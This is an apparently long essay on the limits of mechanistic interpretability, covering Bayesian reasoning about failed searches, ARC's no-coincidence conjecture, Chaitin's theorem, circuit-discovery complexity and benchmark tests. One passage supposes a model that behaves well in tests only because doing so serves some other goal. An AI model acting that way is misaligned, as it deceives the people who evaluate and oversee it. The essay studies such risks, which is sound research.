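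They offer this only as a necessary condition. The evidence they have in mind should move a reasonable person from undecided (a probability of about 0.5) to nearly certain (about 0.99). A method needs an s far above 0.5 to do that, as the calculation below shows.

### How much a failed search changes the probability

Let h be the probability, before the search, that a compact explanation exists, and let f be the false-positive rate. A search can end without a report in two ways. Either no explanation exists and the method correctly reports none, which has probability (1 − h)(1 − f), or an explanation exists and the method misses it, which has probability h(1 − s). By Bayes's theorem,

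P(none exists | none reported) = (1 − h)(1 − f) / [(1 − h)(1 − f) + h(1 − s)]

Hahn and colleagues use the same formula for drug tests.

Among 1,000 behaviours with h = 0.8 and f = 0.1, 800 have compact explanations and 200 do not. The method wrongly produces an explanation for 20 of the 200 and correctly produces none for the other 180. If s = 0.3, it also misses 560 of the 800, so 740 searches fail. No compact explanation exists in 180 of those, or 24 per cent. The figure was 20 per cent before the search, so the failure is almost no evidence that an explanation doesn't exist. If s = 0.95, the method misses only 40 of the 800, and no compact explanation exists in 180 of the 220 failures, or 82 per cent.

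The table gives the probability that no compact explanation exists after one failed search, with f = 0.1 throughout.

| | s = 0.3 | s = 0.6 | s = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **h = 0.5** | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| **h = 0.8** | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| **h = 0.95** | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.49 |

A method with s = 0.6 meets Wykstra's condition, but if h = 0.8, there is probably still an explanation even when the method fails to find one. With that h, s must be above 0.775 for a failure to make it more likely than not that no explanation exists. For a failure to raise someone's confidence that none exists from 0.5 to 0.99, s would have to be at least 0.991.

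A failed search multiplies the odds that no explanation exists by (1 − f)/(1 − s). With f = 0.1, this factor is about 1.3 for s = 0.3 and 18 for s = 0.95. If s equals f, a failure is not evidence either way. If f is larger than s, a failure makes it more likely that an explanation exists. With h = 0.8, s = 0.3 and f = 0.5, the probability that none exists falls from 0.20 to 0.15. Here s has to include searches that report a wrong explanation when a right one exists, since they also report an explanation.

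The formula also assumes a clear difference between finding an explanation and finding none. According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), a falsifiable claim about what causes a fault in a model needs a stable causal unit, predictable effects of interventions and clear criteria for success or failure, and many current interpretations do not meet these requirements. A more lenient standard raises both s and f, because the method then accepts more true explanations and more false ones. If a team chooses its standard after seeing the results, neither number has a definite value.

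Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, argues that the probabilistic approach doesn't fit the sciences of the deep past, where researchers treat missing evidence as significant even though they seldom had much hope of finding any. He thinks they are justified because the absence gives them a framework for investigating related auxiliary hypotheses. This explains well why failed searches are useful. A team that finds no explanation for a chatbot's rhymes may then check whether it applied its sparse autoencoder to the right layer. But although the failed search gives the team a good reason to investigate further, the team still needs to know s to have a good reason to believe that no explanation exists.

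### Why the sensitivity is hard to know

We can't estimate s from a list of successful explanations, because s is a share and the list leaves out the failures. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) warns that the field's narrow scope can lead to cherry-picked achievements, and notes that the field has no accepted measures of how faithful or complete an explanation is.

Sensitivity also varies with the kind of behaviour. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) points out that most of the successes come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. Barez and colleagues warn that mechanistic explanations are difficult to scale to complex behaviours, so a method that finds nine out of ten mechanisms in narrow tasks may find far fewer in a long conversation. The value of s in the formula must therefore be the method's sensitivity for behaviours like the unexplained one.

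False positives are a separate problem. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) examined two ways of reading meaning out of language models and found that much of what they seemed to show came from properties of the data sets and of the methods themselves, although both looked plausible with standard tools. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-scanning study in which an uncorrected analysis found apparent activity in a dead salmon. The paper lists random baselines among its remedies. For example, researchers can run a method on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, and count the explanations the method still reports.

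### Ten failures may be worth little more than one

If ten searches with s = 0.3 and f = 0.1 were independent, ten failures would raise the probability that no explanation exists from 0.20 to about 0.76. But searches by similar methods are not independent, because they miss the same kinds of mechanism. Sparse autoencoders with different dictionaries all represent a network's activity as a sum of a few patterns. If the mechanism behind the chatbot's rhymes does not take that form, ten searches with sparse autoencoders will all miss it.

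Suppose a method can represent only 40 per cent of compact explanations, and finds each of those in three searches out of four. Its sensitivity in a single search is still 0.3 (0.4 × 0.75). Suppose also that its false positives always come from the same behaviours, so repeating the search adds no new ones. With h = 0.8, the probability that no explanation exists is 0.24 after one failure, 0.26 after two and 0.27 after ten. Further failures would leave it at 0.27, because the method can never find the other 60 per cent.

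Perrine, in *Skeptical Theism*, makes the same point about arguments that pile up cases of unexplained suffering, comparing the cases to sunrises. The sun's daily rising and setting is evidence against the theory that the Earth circles the sun while always turning the same side towards it. Once we discard that theory, further sunrises are no evidence against the theory that the Earth circles the sun and also spins. Similarly, the first few failures to find an explanation count against explanations that the method could have found. Further failures of the same kind add almost no evidence.

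A failed search by a different kind of method is stronger evidence than another failure by the same method. Suppose that after the ten failures, a new method also finds nothing. This method can detect half of the explanations the old one could not represent, and it has a false-positive rate of 0.1, unrelated to the old method's errors. Its failure then raises the probability that no explanation exists from 0.27 to 0.40.

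### From "no compact explanation" to "contingent"

A behaviour can appear in every run and still have no compact explanation. Suppose a developer labels half a million pictures by tossing a coin for each, and trains a large network until it reproduces every label. Any run that continues for long enough gives the same answers, so the behaviour is necessary given the recipe. But no rule connects the pictures with their labels, so any account that predicts the network's answers has to include the result of every toss in some form. The chess network's sacrifice may be another case.

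The red-border classifier is the reverse case, a contingent behaviour with a simple mechanism, so as a deduction the inference fails in both directions.

It might still work as a matter of probability, if behaviours without compact explanations tend to vary more from run to run. Let a be the probability that a behaviour without a compact explanation is contingent, and b the same probability for a behaviour that has one. If the outcome of the search bears on contingency only by indicating whether an explanation exists, then

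P(contingent | none reported) = a × P(none exists | none reported) + b × P(one exists | none reported)

Suppose a behaviour has probability a of being contingent if no explanation for it exists, and probability b if one does. If a and b are equal, even a perfect search provides no evidence about contingency. Now suppose a = 0.5 and b = 0.3, and again assume a probability of 0.8 that an explanation exists (h) and a probability of 0.1 that a search reports one when none exists (f). Before any search, the probability that the behaviour is contingent is 0.34. A failed search raises it to 0.35 if the search had a 0.3 chance of finding an existing explanation (s), and to 0.46 if that chance was 0.95.

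It isn't obvious that a is larger than b. A behaviour that depends on thousands of small influences might disappear when the data come in a different order, which would make a larger. But data can force every run to memorise the same untidy facts, while the choice between two neat algorithms may depend on the seed, which would make b larger. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the training for behaviours of both kinds, which would let them measure contingency directly, without the inference.

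Repeating the training with new seeds is the most direct test. If two runs differ only in their seed and only one shows the behaviour, the behaviour is contingent relative to the recipe, provided we classified both models correctly. Showing that a behaviour is nearly necessary takes many more runs, or an argument like the one about the forgotten code word.

Large models may cost too much to retrain from the beginning. A developer can instead restart from a copy saved halfway through and change the order of the remaining data, but this measures p only for runs that share the original first half. Even if the behaviour appears after every restart, a chance event in that first half may have caused it.

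### What each kind of evidence can estimate

Researchers can estimate s by applying a method to networks whose mechanisms they already know, ideally without telling the people searching what those mechanisms are. To estimate f, they need cases with no compact explanation, such as the network that memorised the coin tosses. Repeating the training lets them estimate only p.

The remaining quantity, h, is the hardest to estimate. For some kinds of function, mathematicians may be able to prove that a short description must exist or that none can. Otherwise, researchers can estimate h from r, the share of searches that report an explanation. Solving r = hs + (1 − h)f for h gives h = (r − f)/(s − f), provided that s and f differ.

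We can't work out the share of a large model's behaviours that have explanations (h) from the share that researchers have explained, unless we also know the probability that their method finds an explanation when one exists (s) and the probability that it reports one when none exists (f). Suppose a method reports explanations for 26 per cent of behaviours, and f is 0.1. If s is 0.3, then h is 0.8, and the probability that a behaviour has no explanation after a failed search is 0.24. If s is 0.9, then h is 0.2, and that probability is 0.97.

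When someone finds the cause of a behaviour that had puzzled researchers for years, we learn that earlier searches missed an explanation that existed. A collection of such cases can show that older methods had low sensitivity for behaviours of that kind. We cannot estimate s from these cases alone, because they leave out the behaviours that those methods explained at the first attempt and the ones that nobody has explained yet.

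## Mathematical arguments about whether an explanation exists and can be found

Nobody has proved that π is normal, which roughly means that each of the ten digits makes up a tenth of its decimal expansion. Mathematicians believe it anyway, and one of them, Timothy Gowers, has asked why they are so confident. *A computational no-coincidence principle* gives his answer and tries to turn it into a statement that someone could prove or refute. The paper comes from the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation that looks for mathematical explanations of what neural networks do.

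Suppose the digit 3 made up 11 per cent of the digits of π. A million random digits would contain about 100,000 threes, give or take a few hundred, so 110,000 would be an outrageous coincidence. Under Gowers's no-coincidence principle, any such coincidence in mathematics has a reason. Nobody has seen any sign of a reason for π to favour one digit, least of all a reason that leaves no trace in the first million digits, so mathematicians infer that it favours none. They are relying on a failure to find a reason, but their search had a fairly good chance of finding one if it existed.

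This claim is weaker than the principle of sufficient reason, because it allows small coincidences to have no reason. The reason also need not be a proof. For example, 13 of the primes below 100 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, and 11 leave a remainder of 1. In a certain sense, primes of the first kind are more common in general. Mathematicians understand informally why, but their proof assumes strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis, which is unproved.

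### A conjecture about reversible circuits

To make the principle precise, the Center restated it for logic circuits, which are arrangements of simple gates that turn one string of bits (zeros and ones) into another. These are different from the circuits that researchers look for inside neural networks. A logic circuit is reversible if each of its gates gives different outputs for different inputs, so one can always work back from the output to the input.

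Let C be a reversible circuit that takes and returns 3n bits. C has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

For n = 3, the circuit takes nine bits. The last three must be zeros and the other six are free, which leaves 2⁶ = 64 inputs to consider. If C scrambles its inputs like a random reordering, each of the 64 outputs has a 1 in 8 chance of ending in three zeros. Treating them as independent, the probability that none does is

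(7/8)⁶⁴ ≈ 0.0002

The true figure is lower because a reversible circuit never maps two different inputs to the same output. In general, the probability is about e^(−2ⁿ), which is less than 1 in 10⁴⁴⁴ for n = 10.

Some circuits have P all the same. One of them simply flips every bit, so an input that ends in zeros gives an output that ends in ones. That circuit has P for an obvious reason. The conjecture is that every circuit with P has a reason of some kind, and that a computer can check it. Stated in full, there is an algorithm V, the verifier, which receives a circuit C and a string of bits called the advice. V runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of its input. It also meets two conditions:

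- For every C that has P, there is an advice string, of length at most polynomial in the size of C, with which V accepts C.
- For 99 per cent of random reversible circuits, there is no advice string with which V accepts.

The advice serves as the reason. It doesn't have to prove that C has P, because V may also accept some circuits that lack P. Consider a nine-bit circuit that leaves its first three bits alone and scrambles the other six without any pattern. Only the three middle bits matter, so there are 8 chances of a hit instead of 64, and the probability of no hit is (7/8)⁸, or about 0.34. Pointing out the three idle bits makes P unsurprising, though about two-thirds of such circuits lack it. Similarly, untreated syphilis explains a case of paresis even though most infected people never develop the disease.

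The 99 per cent matters because a perfect verifier probably does not exist. Any ordinary circuit D that outputs 0 or 1 on an n-bit input x can be turned into a reversible circuit that takes three n-bit strings x, y and z, returns them unchanged if D(x) = 1, and flips every bit of z if D(x) = 0. This reversible circuit has P exactly when D never outputs 1. Short, infallible certificates for P would therefore give short, infallible proofs of impossibility for every set of logical conditions that cannot be satisfied. That would mean NP = coNP, which most computer scientists think is false.

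The Center arrived at P after trying a simpler property, that a circuit outputs 1 on every input. A verifier could test that well enough by running a few random inputs, without any advice. Sampling doesn't work for P because violations are too rare to turn up in a few samples when n is large.

### How much the conjecture would show about networks

A trained network makes far smaller errors on its training data than a network with random weights. The Alignment Research Center thinks this surprising property must have an explanation, because it believes more generally that all surprising mathematical structure has one. The conjecture is its attempt to make that belief testable. If the conjecture turned out to be false, the Center might lose faith that networks are explainable in its sense and change its research direction.

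The Center has not announced a proof or a refutation. It suspects that if the conjecture is true, the standard axioms of mathematics cannot settle it, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has P by chance. It still thinks researchers could find a particular verifier that very probably works.

Even a proof of the conjecture would not show that compact explanations exist, because "polynomial length" allows the advice to be longer than the circuit it explains. The Center thinks advice of roughly the circuit's own length would be enough, but an account of a network that is as long as its list of weights is not compact.

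The principle also applies only to outrageous coincidences, so it leaves some questions about odd behaviour unanswered. For example, in 3 of 20 training runs, the chatbot rhymes whenever the subject is drains. Unstructured text would almost never rhyme on every such occasion, so something in the weights of those three models must produce the rhymes. But an outcome that occurs in 15 per cent of runs is not an outrageous coincidence, so the principle doesn't imply that there is any reason why these three seeds led to rhyming beyond the details of each run.

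### Tests on random networks

Because reversible circuits are very different from neural networks, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) looked for a closer case in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*. They asked when a network with random weights behaves like a random function, giving nearly unrelated outputs for different inputs. Such a baseline is needed to calculate how surprising a property is.

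In a very wide network with suitably scaled weights, the outputs become nearly independent if the activation function averages zero over a standard bell curve, and otherwise they stay correlated. The activation function is the simple non-linear rule that each artificial neuron applies to its input. The common function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, averages about 0.4, so a network that uses it has correlated outputs. Subtracting that average from ReLU makes the outputs nearly independent. The S-shaped function tanh already averages zero and needs no change.

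The proof tracks the correlation k between the network's responses to two inputs as they pass through the layers. Each layer replaces k with a new value that depends only on the old one. Suppose this new value is 0.5k + 0.5k² for an invented activation function with zero average. A correlation of 0.8 then falls to 0.72 after one layer, 0.26 after five and 0.01 after ten. If the function has a non-zero average, the rule gains a constant term. With 0.2 + 0.4k + 0.4k², for example, the correlation approaches 0.5 and stays near it however many layers are added.

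Dunbar and Aaronson then restated the conjecture for random tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs. They replaced P with the property that none of the 2ⁿ inputs made up of 1s and −1s gives an output whose n numbers are all negative. As stated, this property is not rare enough. Each input has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of an all-negative output, so on average there is one such output per network, and if the outputs are independent, about 37 per cent of networks have none. No verifier could accept all of those networks and still reject 99 per cent of random ones. The property would be rare again if it covered only half of the output numbers. Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether their version is true.

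The Alignment Research Center has meanwhile adopted a more practical aim. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposes that reasoning from a network's structure could estimate the network's average output at least as well as running random inputs through it for the same amount of time. The reasoning may use an explanation about as long as the list of weights. A method that only ran the network and extrapolated would not count, because it would infer that the average has a reason without finding that reason. The Center acknowledges that it has no formal definition of this requirement.

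Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) did this for one kind of network in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) alternates between multiplying its activity by a table of weights and applying an activation function. From the weights of a particular random MLP, they estimate its average output over inputs drawn from a bell curve, without running the network on any inputs.

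If a neuron's input follows a standard bell curve, its average output after ReLU is 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. A neuron in the next layer receives a weighted sum of such outputs, so its average input is the same weighted sum of their averages. Repeating this through the layers gives a first estimate. To improve it, Wu and colleagues also track how widely each neuron's activity varies, how pairs of neurons vary together, and higher-order cumulants, which measure departures from a bell curve. When they track cumulants up to order K in a network of width n, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ.

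In networks of width 256, the best versions of the method beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the versions that tracked cumulants up to order 4 did worse than sampling, although the theory predicts that they would beat it again in wider networks. The method did especially well on rare events. With about the computation needed for 5,695 samples, its error stayed below 30 per cent for probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1 in 5,695. Sampling with the same computation would almost always estimate such probabilities as zero.

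Both results are advances in predicting a network's behaviour from its weights, but neither shows that trained networks have explanations. It is safe to assume that random weights have no structure beyond what a few statistics capture, but training adds structure. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one, the small network learned slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training, perhaps because the method's accuracy guarantees cover random weights, not partly trained ones. They suggest separating a trained network's weights into a structured part and a random part, and think that identifying the structured part will probably require a record of training. Another unsolved problem is that real inputs, such as text, do not follow a formula.

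### Facts that are brute from inside the model

The Alignment Research Center scores explanations by surprise accounting, which adds the information needed to state an explanation to the surprise that remains once we have it. The Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* illustrates this with a logic circuit that takes eight bits and always outputs TRUE. If the output for each of the 256 possible inputs were a coin toss, the result would carry 256 bits of surprise. But the last gate is an OR gate, which outputs TRUE for three-quarters of random inputs. Stating this takes 1 bit and lowers the total to about 107. A better explanation is that the lower half of the circuit is an exact negation of the upper half, so one of them is always true. This takes 23 bits to state and leaves no surprise.

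This gives a rule for when to stop looking for a better explanation. If a network has memorised a list of facts, a table of those facts is a good enough explanation unless another account has a lower total. For the network that learned half a million coin tosses, the table is almost certainly the best account.

Much of what a language model learns is of this kind. Given the word "Barack", GPT-2 continues with "Obama". Researchers may find out how the weights retrieve the name, but the weights don't show why it is Obama rather than another name. The history of one family and one election explains that, so the fact is brute only from inside the model. It is also close to necessary relative to the training recipe, since nearly any run that learns well from the same text will learn the name.

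Facts like this are a problem for anyone who hopes to explain everything a network does. If some regularities need no explanation inside the network, we need a way to tell which ones. For example, a model may behave well in tests whenever the prompt asks it to, and this regularity also has roots in the training data. If we accept it as needing no explanation inside the network, we will overlook a model that behaves well in tests only because doing so serves some other goal.

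Demanding too much compactness from an explanation is also a mistake. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon circles the Earth, but nothing that connects the two. A search that rewards compactness would lead towards Newton's theory of gravity, which accounts for both facts but plays no part in how the model works. The search might then never explain the behaviour that matters.

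The Center's researchers hope to avoid choosing by hand which facts an explanation can take as starting points. Training already settles, in effect, which facts a network stores separately and which it derives from something more general. They want a measure of explanation that follows the same division, so that "Obama" counts as a starting point but a deceptive strategy, which the network has to derive, does not. Nobody has built such a measure. It isn't clear what it would mean for a small network trained to find the second-largest number in a list, since it hardly makes sense to say that such a network "knows" things. The researchers accept that any realistic use of their methods will have to deal with learned facts such as "Obama", but they expect the problem to become clearer once they have a precise notion of explanation.

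They also allow for features of a network that exist for no reason. In an example from the Alignment Research Center, a circuit takes 100 bits as input, but only the first ten affect its output. A rough calculation suggests that it should output 1 half the time, but it does so for 49 per cent of the 1,024 combinations of those ten bits. Because only ten bits matter, a difference of one percentage point is ordinary luck and has no further explanation. The only way to learn the exact figure is to check the combinations.

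### Explanations that people could understand

The Center does not expect people to understand its explanations, which might be as incomprehensible as the network itself. An algorithm would use them to estimate, for instance, how often a model does something catastrophic. Most interpretability researchers want explanations they can understand. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) states this hope as a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which says roughly that people can understand the algorithms learned by networks that generalise, meaning networks that do well on cases that were not in their training data.

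In its strong form, the principle is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of such a system, and in its weak form, that they can understand most of it. Both versions apply only to systems within some "explanatory complexity class", a term that Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave for others to define. People may need a great deal of time, as well as notes, tools and well-made explanations. The principle rules out a large role for "alien concepts", which affect a network's computations but which no amount of teaching or translation could make clear to a human.

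Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that mechanistic interpretability needs at least the weak form of the principle, because otherwise its practitioners would be looking for explanations they could not understand. They offer no argument that the principle is true. They compare the idea to the universality of computers. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other, given enough time and memory, and perhaps minds of a certain kind can likewise understand one another.

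The comparison helps less than it seems to, because a person can imitate a computation without understanding it. Someone could work through a language model's arithmetic by hand. A model with a billion weights needs about two billion operations for each token, so at one operation a second the first token would take more than 60 years, and the person might still not understand why the model produced it. Universality guarantees only that people can follow the steps, so a defender of Explanatory Optimism still needs to show that the steps can always be summarised in terms a person can understand.

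The Center's claim is weaker because it doesn't require explanations that people can read, but it is also broader, covering everything that contributes to a network's success, including memorised facts. Both claims could be true. It is also possible that every surprising behaviour has an explanation in the Center's sense, but that many have none a person could understand. A researcher looking for a readable explanation of one of these latter behaviours would not find one, even with a better method of the same kind.

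### Chaitin's theorem

Proving that a behaviour has no compact explanation would end the search for one, but the Alignment Research Center points out that a lack of structure is generally hard to prove, and gives the normality of π as an example. A theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in the 1970s shows that such proofs are mostly impossible for a natural measure of structure.

The Kolmogorov complexity K(s) of a string s is the length of the shortest computer program that prints s and then stops. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print it. A typical string of a million coin tosses can't be printed by a program much shorter than itself, because there are too few short programs. There are 2^1,000,000 strings of a million bits but fewer than 2^999,990 programs shorter than 999,990 bits, so fewer than 1 string in 1,000 can be shortened by more than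 ten bits.

Chaitin showed that any consistent formal theory whose axioms and rules a computer can apply has a limit L such that the theory cannot prove K(s) > L for any particular string s, where K(s) is the length of the shortest program that prints s. Suppose a theory could prove that some string has a complexity above 10,000 bits. We could then write a program that goes through the theory's proofs in order, stops at the first proof of a statement of the form "K(s) > 10,000", and prints that s. The program has to contain the axioms, the rules and the number 10,000, which might take 5,000 bits. It would then print a string that no program of up to 10,000 bits can print, which is a contradiction, so the theory contains no such proof. Nearly all long strings have a complexity above L, but the theory cannot prove this for any of them.

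The weights of a large language model take up billions of bits, far more than the axioms of mathematics. A claim that no program under a million bits could reproduce the model's behaviour would therefore be well above the limit. This may suggest that a failed search can never establish that there was nothing to find.

This doesn't follow for searches with limits on length and time. K(s) is defined over all programs, including those that run for longer than the age of the universe before printing anything. An explanation that takes that long to apply is useless. If we ask only for explanations of at most 30 bits that give their answer within a million steps, a computer can try all two billion or so candidates, and if none works, that proves none exists. The same procedure would work in principle with a limit of 1,000 bits, but it would have to try about 10³⁰¹ candidates. The obstacle is the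 amount of computation required, which Chaitin's theorem does not address.

People also seldom need a proof. Someone who watched the half-million coins land knows that the results had less than a one-in-a-million chance of having a description more than 20 bits shorter than the full list. That person can be practically certain that the labels have no compact description, although nobody could prove it from the labels alone. The certainty comes from knowing how the labels were produced, so knowing how a network arose can sometimes justify a conclusion that examining the finished network cannot.

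### The cost of finding a circuit

Finding an explanation that exists can also take too much computation. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham (2024) analysed how the computation needed to find circuits in multilayer perceptrons grows with the size of the network. One task they studied is finding the smallest set of neurons that reproduces the network's output on a given input when the rest are removed.

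Trying every set is impractical, because a network of just 300 neurons has about 10⁹⁰ of them. Adolfi and colleagues proved that the task is NP-hard, which means that a method that solved every case quickly could also be used to solve many other problems quickly, including many in scheduling and route planning. Computer scientists have looked for fast general methods for those problems for decades without success. The task becomes harder still if the circuit has to reproduce the network's output on every possible input.

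Many versions of the task remain hard even if the researcher accepts a circuit that is only close to the smallest. Knowing that the circuit is small does not always help either. A network of 1,000 neurons contains about 3 × 10²³ different sets of ten neurons, and for some of these tasks the work probably has to rise steeply as both the network and the circuit grow.

Finding a set of neurons is easy if the set only has to reproduce the output on one input and include at least one neuron it cannot do without. If we list the neurons and remove them one by one from the top, the output starts out right and ends up wrong, so at some point removing one more neuron turns a right output into a wrong one. We can find such a point by testing the halfway mark and then repeatedly halving the remaining stretch, which takes about ten tests for 1,000 neurons. The neurons left just before that removal form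 the circuit. It may be much larger than necessary, and listing the neurons in a different order may give a different circuit.

All these hardness results concern the worst case. If the usual assumptions of computer science hold, any fast method must fail on some networks. Theorists typically prove this by constructing networks that encode difficult puzzles, and training might never produce anything like them. Scheduling in general is NP-hard, yet practical programs often solve large scheduling problems, because the problems people have tend to be easier than the worst ones. Nobody has shown whether trained networks are typically easy in this way or hard. Cryptography gives a reason for caution, since under standard assumptions some structure can exist and yet be infeasible to detect.

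The computational hardness of finding an explanation is not evidence that none exists. In the task that Adolfi and colleagues studied, a smallest circuit always exists because the whole network reproduces its own output. The only difficulty is finding the smallest one. If trained networks resemble the hard cases, fast methods will often miss explanations that exist.

The results also assume that the researcher starts with the finished weights. The Alignment Research Center wants to build its explanations during training, recording each piece of structure as it forms. It conjectures that this should never take much longer than the training. By the end of 2025, it had made partial progress on the case of a very wide network with two layers of weights, where training changes only the second layer.

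## Tests of interpretability methods on systems whose workings are known

The most direct way to estimate a method's sensitivity and false-positive rate is to test it on systems whose workings are known. An ordinary trained network is unsuitable because nobody knows the correct explanation of its behaviour. Researchers have used a computer chip, networks built to implement a chosen algorithm, language models with implanted behaviours, and networks with random weights.

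### A microprocessor examined like a brain

Neuroscientists have the same difficulty with brains. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording therefore applied standard neuroscience methods to a chip that engineers fully understand, the MOS 6502. A nearly identical version of the chip powered an Atari games console. The Visual6502 team had photographed the 6502 under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, so a computer could simulate the chip and record every transistor at every moment. Jonas and Kording simulated the start of three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) and treated each game as one of the chip's behaviours.

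A good explanation of how the chip works was already known, and engineering students learn it. The chip fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it. It then moves numbers between small stores called registers, or sends them to an arithmetic unit. That unit contains adders, which are built from logic gates, each made of a few transistors.

In "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" (2017), Jonas and Kording removed transistors one at a time from a simulated chip, much as a neuroscientist might damage small regions of a brain, and checked whether each of three games still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 were needed by some games but not others, and some of these were needed by only one game. Even those transistors are not specialised for a game. Each does a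 small part of a general operation such as addition, so it would be wrong to conclude from this test that the chip has Donkey Kong transistors.

The recordings were misleading too. A few transistors switched on most often when the latest pixel had a certain brightness, as some visual neurons respond to certain sights. But the five that Jonas and Kording examined had no direct part in setting the brightness. Whole regions of the chip showed rhythms like brain waves, which were side effects of the computation. To find out which regions influence each other, Jonas and Kording tested whether past activity in one region helped to predict activity in another. They correctly found that the registers influence the accumulator, a store for results. But for Pitfall the test failed to detect the accumulator's influence on the registers, and for Donkey Kong it falsely indicated communication between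 two independent parts of the decoder.

One analysis compressed the activity of all the transistors into six patterns and recovered some real signals, including the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. But nobody could have worked out from these results that the chip fetches instructions, decodes them and calculates. Jonas and Kording did not compute a sensitivity, but every method failed to produce the explanation they wanted, even with complete and noiseless data.

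They suspected that the choice of behaviour was partly to blame. A game uses many operations at once, and removing transistors might have taught them more if the chip had repeated a single operation. Researchers who look for circuits in language models now usually isolate one narrow task. The study therefore shows what a method can miss, but we can't use its failures to estimate how sensitive current methods are.

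### Transformers with built-in algorithms

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Their layers contain attention heads, which move information between tokens, and small multilayer perceptrons, which process each token separately. A tool called Tracr converts a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the network's workings are known in advance. Unlike in a trained network, most of the weights and activations are zero, and the same neurons are never used for several features.

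Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained more realistic networks to follow known programs. They first assigned each step of a program to an attention head or perceptron. During training, they ran the network on two inputs and copied the activity of an assigned part from one run into the other. They made the corresponding swap in the program and penalised the network if its output differed from the program's. An earlier version of this technique used only this penalty, and parts without an assigned step ended up contributing to the output. Gupta and colleagues therefore also swapped the activity of the unassigned parts and penalised any change in the output.

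The resulting collection has 86 small transformers, 85 of which follow Tracr programs. The remaining one completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the right name, a task known as indirect object identification.

Gupta and colleagues used 16 of the program-based models to compare five methods for finding circuits. Each method ranks the network's connections by importance. A common measure of such a ranking, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen connection from the true circuit ranks above a randomly chosen one from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1.

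ACDC works backwards from the output and discards connections whose removal makes little difference. It did clearly better than subnetwork probing, which learns which components it can switch off. A randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen subnetwork probing score about 74 per cent of the time. An earlier comparison had shown no clear difference, but it relied mostly on circuits that people had worked out by hand, which are an unreliable standard for scoring methods. Gupta and colleagues found, for example, that some components outside the accepted circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 affected the output more than some components inside it.

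Edge attribution patching, a fast method, did badly on the 16 models with known circuits. It estimates the importance of a connection from gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes. The gradients in these networks were unusually small, possibly because Gupta and colleagues trained them until they matched their programs perfectly. The low score may therefore reflect how the test networks were trained more than how well the method works on ordinary ones.

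The circuits are also exact only for the kind of intervention used in training. In one model, copying activity from another input into a part outside the circuit never changed the output, but setting the activity of such a part to zero changed it 75 per cent of the time for the median part. Gupta and colleagues note that researchers widely consider setting activity to zero unreliable, but also acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely true.

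### Scores on a shared benchmark

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compared methods on one network with a known circuit and four ordinary language models with up to 8 billion weights. For the ordinary models, where nobody knows the true circuit, it measured how far the behaviour of the circuits a method finds is from that of the whole model, averaged over circuits of many sizes. A distance of 0 is best. The table gives some results for indirect object identification.

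| Method | AUROC, known circuit | Distance, GPT-2 Small | Distance, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| The same, with gradients averaged over several steps | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes (no interventions) | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Exact patching swaps each connection's activity and measures the effect directly, while edge attribution patching only approximates the effect. Exact patching nevertheless did worse than chance at ranking the true connections. Mueller and colleagues suggest this may be because it is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and because it tests connections one at a time, which may not predict what happens when many change together. In GPT-2, circuits found by exact patching reproduced the model's behaviour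 almost perfectly. The contrast isn't proof, because the networks differ, but a circuit that reproduces a behaviour well may still not be the one the network uses.

A method with an AUROC of 0.81 can still miss many true connections. If the scores of true and false connections follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that accepts 10 per cent of the false connections accepts just under half of the true ones. Finding a whole circuit is harder than finding single connections. A method that finds each of 20 connections with probability 0.9, independently, finds all 20 only about 12 per cent of the time.

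The benchmark also tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular quantity. Suppose a model adds 17 and 25 by carrying a 1 from the units to the tens. Adding 30 and 47 involves no carry. If a researcher has found where the model stores the carry, copying the activity there from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32.

The most successful method, distributed alignment search, learns which directions in a model's activity behave like a quantity the researcher has chosen. When that quantity was the position of the right answer to a multiple-choice question, swapping it at the best layer produced the predicted output in 93 per cent of cases in Gemma-2, 91 per cent in Llama-3.1 and 100 per cent in Qwen-2.5. For the carry, no method exceeded 44 per cent in Gemma-2, which was no better than chance, or 65 per cent in Llama-3.1.

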